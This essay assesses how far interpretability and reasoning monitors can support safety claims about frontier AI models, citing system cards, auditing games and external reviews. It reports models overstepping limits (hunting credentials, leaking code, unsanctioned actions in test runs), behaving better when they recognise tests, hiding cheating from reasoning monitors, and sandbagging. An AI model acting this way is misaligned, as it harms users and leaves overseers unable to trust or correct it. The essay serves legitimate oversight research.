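*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment in which bank loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. This supports the "effective challenge" that US bank supervisors have long asked for, but the experiment concerned decisions on single loans rather than approval of a whole model.

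Validators might do better than the people in these studies. They have days instead of minutes, they know the usual faults, and they can often query the model. But they may be under pressure to approve it, and Chan's results suggest that incentives can stop people from looking. Half of Adebayo's participants had trained models themselves, so their results are a reason not to assume that expertise is enough.

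A direct test would give two groups of validators the same number of hours to look for faults in a credit model. Both groups could query the model, but only one would receive SHAP charts. Within each group, some validators would get a model with a planted fault and others would get a sound one, to measure false alarms. If the charts raised the detection rate from 30% to 50%, the researchers would need about 90 validators with the faulty model in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few banks could supply that many, so a regulator or an industry body would probably have to organise the test.

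## What can developers of the most capable models show from looking inside them?

AI laboratories have planted faults in models to test whether researchers can find them, but nobody seems to have run that kind of experiment to see whether charts help bank validators find faults in a credit model. The laboratories have good reason to run these tests, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now base some safety claims about their most capable models on mechanistic interpretability, or on the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because the companies keep the weights, and often the full reasoning, private.

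The claims are also more ambitious than a bank's. A bank's refusal letter explains one decision, while a laboratory may want to assure the public that a model has no hidden aims, that it behaves as well in use as in tests, or that a monitor would detect it if it didn't.

### Signs of concealment inside Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a few vetted partners the same model, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicate that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

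To make a finding like this, researchers have to translate the model's internal activity into something readable. At each token, a layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, $h$. A single number rarely means anything by itself, so researchers often use dictionary learning, which rewrites the list as a sum of recurring patterns:

$$h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and $a_k$ is its strength at that token. The procedure chooses the patterns so that only a few are active at once. Researchers then look up the texts in which a feature is strongest and label it. If it is strongest in passages about people hiding what they did, they might call it "concealment". If the model later deletes a file that the user told it to leave alone, researchers can check whether that feature is active.

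Anthropic studied an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, using dictionary learning and "activation verbalizers", which turn internal activity into text. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an online summary of that model's system card, describes the episodes Anthropic examined. These included searching the memory of running programs for login credentials and posting confidential code on a public page against the user's intent. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. *Section 4a* of the same summary reports that such features were active even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them.

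A monitor that read only the text would have missed those signs. But an active feature shows that the model represents an idea, not that it intends anything. A model summarising a thriller about embezzlement also represents concealment. A feature's label is the researchers' interpretation of a set of examples, and may be too broad.

False alarms are also a problem if a company wants to monitor every conversation this way. Suppose a concealment feature is active in 90% of deceptive episodes and 1% of ordinary ones, and one episode in 1,000 is deceptive. Only about 8% of the alarms would be real. Researchers avoid most of this problem when they start from an episode they already know was harmful and ask what happened inside the model at that moment.

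### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, voiced such suspicions in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. Anthropic's researchers therefore asked how the model would behave if it did not suspect anything. In outline, the method has four steps:

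1. Record the internal activity on texts that look like tests and on texts that look like real use.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The difference, $v$, is a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test".
3. Run the behaviour tests again while subtracting some multiple of $v$ at every token, so that the activity becomes $h - c\,v$.
4. Compare the rate of misbehaviour with and without the subtraction.

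Subtracting some of these directions made misbehaviour more common, so part of the model's good conduct seems to have depended on recognising the tests. Anthropic still judged the model better behaved than its predecessors. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than seeing that a feature is active, but it is not conclusive, because a large enough change in any direction can make a model behave oddly. Subtracting random directions of the same size helps to rule that out.

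Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5. The model often recognised that it was being tested or graded, sometimes without its output mentioning this. Internal signs that it expected a grader became more common during training, but were less common in deployment. Readers of the card's behaviour scores need this information because it shows that Anthropic measured the scores under different conditions from those in which customers use the model.

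### Claims that rest on written reasoning

OpenAI has relied more on the text that its models produce before answering. In its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), it reported using a language model to check the reasoning behind a large sample of responses for deception, such as falsely claiming to have used a tool. This monitor flagged 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version and 4.8% from its predecessor, o3. OpenAI put the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. If those figures held for GPT-5, the true rate of deception was about 2.0%, because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out.

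This claim is unusually good because it includes an error rate. But people can only label deception they can see in the reasoning, so if a model misleads a user without writing anything suspicious there, the case counts as neither a hit nor a miss. The comparison with o3 also assumes that GPT-5 is no better at keeping deception out of its reasoning.

Google DeepMind's argument depends more on what its models can't do. In its Frontier Safety Framework, the company names automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as a first safeguard against deception, but accepts that this may not be enough once a model can reason effectively in ways a monitor can't follow. It therefore tests whether its models can evade oversight. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues described 16 such tests and found that no model showed a worrying level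 of ability, though this is reassuring only if the models were trying to succeed.

Google also uses internal analysis for the more modest purpose of detecting misuse of Gemini, such as hacking. It has deployed probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Its researchers found that earlier probes worked badly when conversations were much longer than the training examples, and they redesigned the probes. They could find the fault because they had labelled examples of hacking requests, but nobody has a comparable set for hidden objectives that arise naturally.

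### Their weight in a release decision

None of this evidence alone determines whether a model is released. Anthropic released Fable 5 although its own analysis suggested that the model knew when it was breaking rules. Anthropic said at the time that misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that conflicts with what the developer or user intends, was low and similar to that of the previous model, Opus 4.8. The special safeguards in Fable 5 mostly address misuse by people, such as hacking and weapons research.

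The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the weight easier to see. Its argument on misalignment has eight main claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and it rests on four supports:

| Support | Conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
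| Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment, which includes the internal analyses | Unlikely |

One of the eight claims has four supports, and internal analysis is part of one of them. Other claims are that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the damage.

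Four separate reasons to think something is unlikely can justify calling it "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. The first and fourth reasons may well share one. Experience with earlier models is reassuring partly because Anthropic's assessments of them found nothing severe. If the assessment methods miss severe problems, both reasons fail. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

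Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, with about a dozen assessments running in parallel, before staff could use the model in agentic tools. According to *Section 4a*, the review found no coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours.

### Searching for a planted objective

To find out whether such methods work, researchers need a model with a known fault. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 strange preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, and taught a version of Claude that reward models (the programs that score answers during training) had these preferences. They then trained it to exploit most of them and to avoid admitting it. The resulting model tried to get high scores, even by exploiting preferences that the training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

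Four teams then searched the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read answers, and it failed. The successful teams used dictionary learning, but also trick prompts and searches of the training data, so the exercise can't show how much interpretability contributed. Four teams are also too few to show much about the effect of access. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted one.

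Later exercises reported more figures and less favorable results. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent with interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many runs.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) compared tools more directly. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't reveal when asked. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the investigating agent, but it did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being tested. Some tools produced useful evidence in isolation but didn't help the agent because it failed to use them well.

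In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train models to underperform on purpose and another team try to distinguish them from normal models. Neither black-box methods nor analysis of the models' internals did so reliably. Training the models briefly on correct answers restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved normal models too, which made them look as if they had also been trained to underperform.

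The detection rate determines how much a clean result is worth. Let $p$ be the chance that a model has a hidden objective before the audit, and $d$ the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 5%. A clean audit lowers that probability only to 4.4% at the single agent's 13% detection rate, and to 3.0% at the combined agents' 42%. Lowering it to 1% would require an audit that finds about 81% of hidden objectives. Finding something is much more informative, because the auditor can then check it by other means.

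Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes introspection adapters (April 2026), a technique that trains a language model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. These reports could give auditors leads with little effort, but researchers have to train and test the technique on models whose learned behaviours they already know.

### Planted and natural faults

Even these detection rates may not apply to faults that nobody planted. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short, narrow round of extra training, which leaves traces in the model's internal activity. Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this activity before and after such training, on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and could tell from the difference alone what the training had been about. A fault that develops gradually over months of varied training may leave no such trace, and there may be no earlier,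 sound version of the model to compare with.

How easily investigators find a planted fault also depends on how researchers planted it. In AuditBench, investigators found behaviours more easily when the models had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Marks and colleagues had used documents about reward models. Such documents give an investigator a topic to search for.

Players in an auditing game also know more than a real auditor: that something is probably wrong, that it can be described in a sentence, and that somebody can confirm it when they find it. A tendency that arises naturally might be a vague mixture, such as cutting corners when a task is long and the instructions are ambiguous. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues simulated did much worse on new types of lie, even with full access to the models.

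Tests on planted faults can also underestimate how well the methods find natural ones. Researchers often train the test models to deny having the fault, and a natural fault may be much less well hidden. This is hard to check because nobody knows which natural faults the methods have missed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tested Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's June system card had already described reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. But AISI had to run the test to learn that this would happen in about a fifth of runs under its conditions. A reader could not have predicted that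 rate from knowing that the model sometimes acts this way, or even that it represents the act as a transgression.

### How often reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Written reasoning is easier to test, because researchers can plant hints in the prompt instead of a fault in the model. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues did this and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

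Some of the hints were the kind an auditor would most want to know about, such as one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used this hint, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. The models also disclosed hints less often on harder questions. More training on getting answers right raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

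Young (2026) found higher rates, up to about 90%, in a test of open models. The models and questions differ between studies, and the rates depend on how researchers classify the answers, so these results don't show a steady improvement.

These studies probably understate how useful a model's written reasoning is for catching serious misconduct. A model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without any reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that the models had to work out step by step, and their reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hints. A plan to break into a server also takes many steps. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

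That advantage may not last. Baker and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Companies therefore try not to grade the reasoning, but Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed reasoning to grading pressure, "quite a lot" according to a heading in Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was denser, contained more jargon and was harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

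Analyzing a model's internals could provide a check on its written reasoning, as it did for Mythos Preview. If a concealment feature is active but the reasoning doesn't mention concealment, the monitor's record for that episode is suspect. A developer could publish how often that happens, which would be more informative than a general statement that it monitors the reasoning.

### METR's review of the risk report

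METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

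If METR is right, the safety argument does not yet depend much on evidence from inside the models. It would have to depend on that evidence more as the models improve, because the argument from limited capability gets weaker with each release.

METR disclosed the review's limits. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check whether the conclusions followed from the stated findings, but they couldn't test whether a label such as "concealment" correctly described a feature. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

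Reading a company's argument carefully can still expose errors. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that AI would automate research, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed with that report's conclusion too, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Even an accurate analysis of a model's internals in one set of test scenarios may therefore reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

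### Assessors inside the companies

Reviewers who work inside a company could test the findings themselves. METR had some of this access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine internal models and their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

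On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Task | May see | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring systems | Two reports. Information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
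| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing model internals | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Its own findings, subject to redactions and delays |
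| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and manipulation | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Its own report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research has the assignment closest to an explainability claim. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of their four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. A clear answer would help people decide how much to rely on a reasoning monitor.

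Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, including those on internal models. The public won't see them, even though some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, as Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo also points out that tests of finished models could not have caught that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

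Goodfire is the only interpretability company among the four, and its arrangement offers outsiders the least assurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Helping a developer find faults is valuable, but customers can't infer from Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models that Goodfire has vouched for the models.

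Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says the assessors have narrow scopes, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

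Giving an outside evaluator wide access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers got METR's judgement and a description of what was missing. This is worth much more than the company's own word, but readers still have to trust METR.

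OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the underlying accord as nonbinding. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who never looks inside a model. The control standards may matter more if they specify what the auditor has to test.

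### Interpretability as audit evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects interpretability to become a routine part of such audits. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compared it to a brain scan for AI models and set a goal for it to reliably detect most of their problems by 2027. Supporters can point out that the work on Sonnet 4.5 found something about a real model that its answers alone would not have shown. They can also argue that interpretability will be needed most when other methods stop working. Behavioural results are hard to trust if a model recognises every test, and a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss plans the model has learned to leave out of it.

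Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will ever be reliable enough to rule out deception. He argued in 2025 that researchers can't tell how much of a model their tools leave unexplained, so finding no deceptive feature doesn't show that none exists. He wants interpretability to be one layer of defence among several. His team had found that probes using dictionary features were worse at detecting harmful requests than simple probes on the model's raw activity. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described the team's decision to judge its methods by testable tasks on current models.

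In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants companies to publish more of the evidence first.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei's goal is a prediction, while Nanda and Cotra mostly describe what the methods can do today. On present evidence, internal analysis is good for finding possible problems to investigate and for testing a specific suspicion, such as that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. It is a poor basis for claiming that a model has no hidden faults.

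Developers could collect better evidence by predicting natural faults. Before each release, an interpretability team would write down what it expects the model to do wrong, without seeing the results of behavioural tests, and give the list to an embedded assessor. A second team would make its own list from those tests alone. After six months of use, the assessor would compare both lists with the faults found by then. If the interpretability team had predicted eight of 20 faults, and the second team had missed five of those eight, outsiders would have a first estimate of what looking inside adds. The assessor would also have to count the predictions that didn't come true, because a team could predict every real fault by listing every conceivable one.
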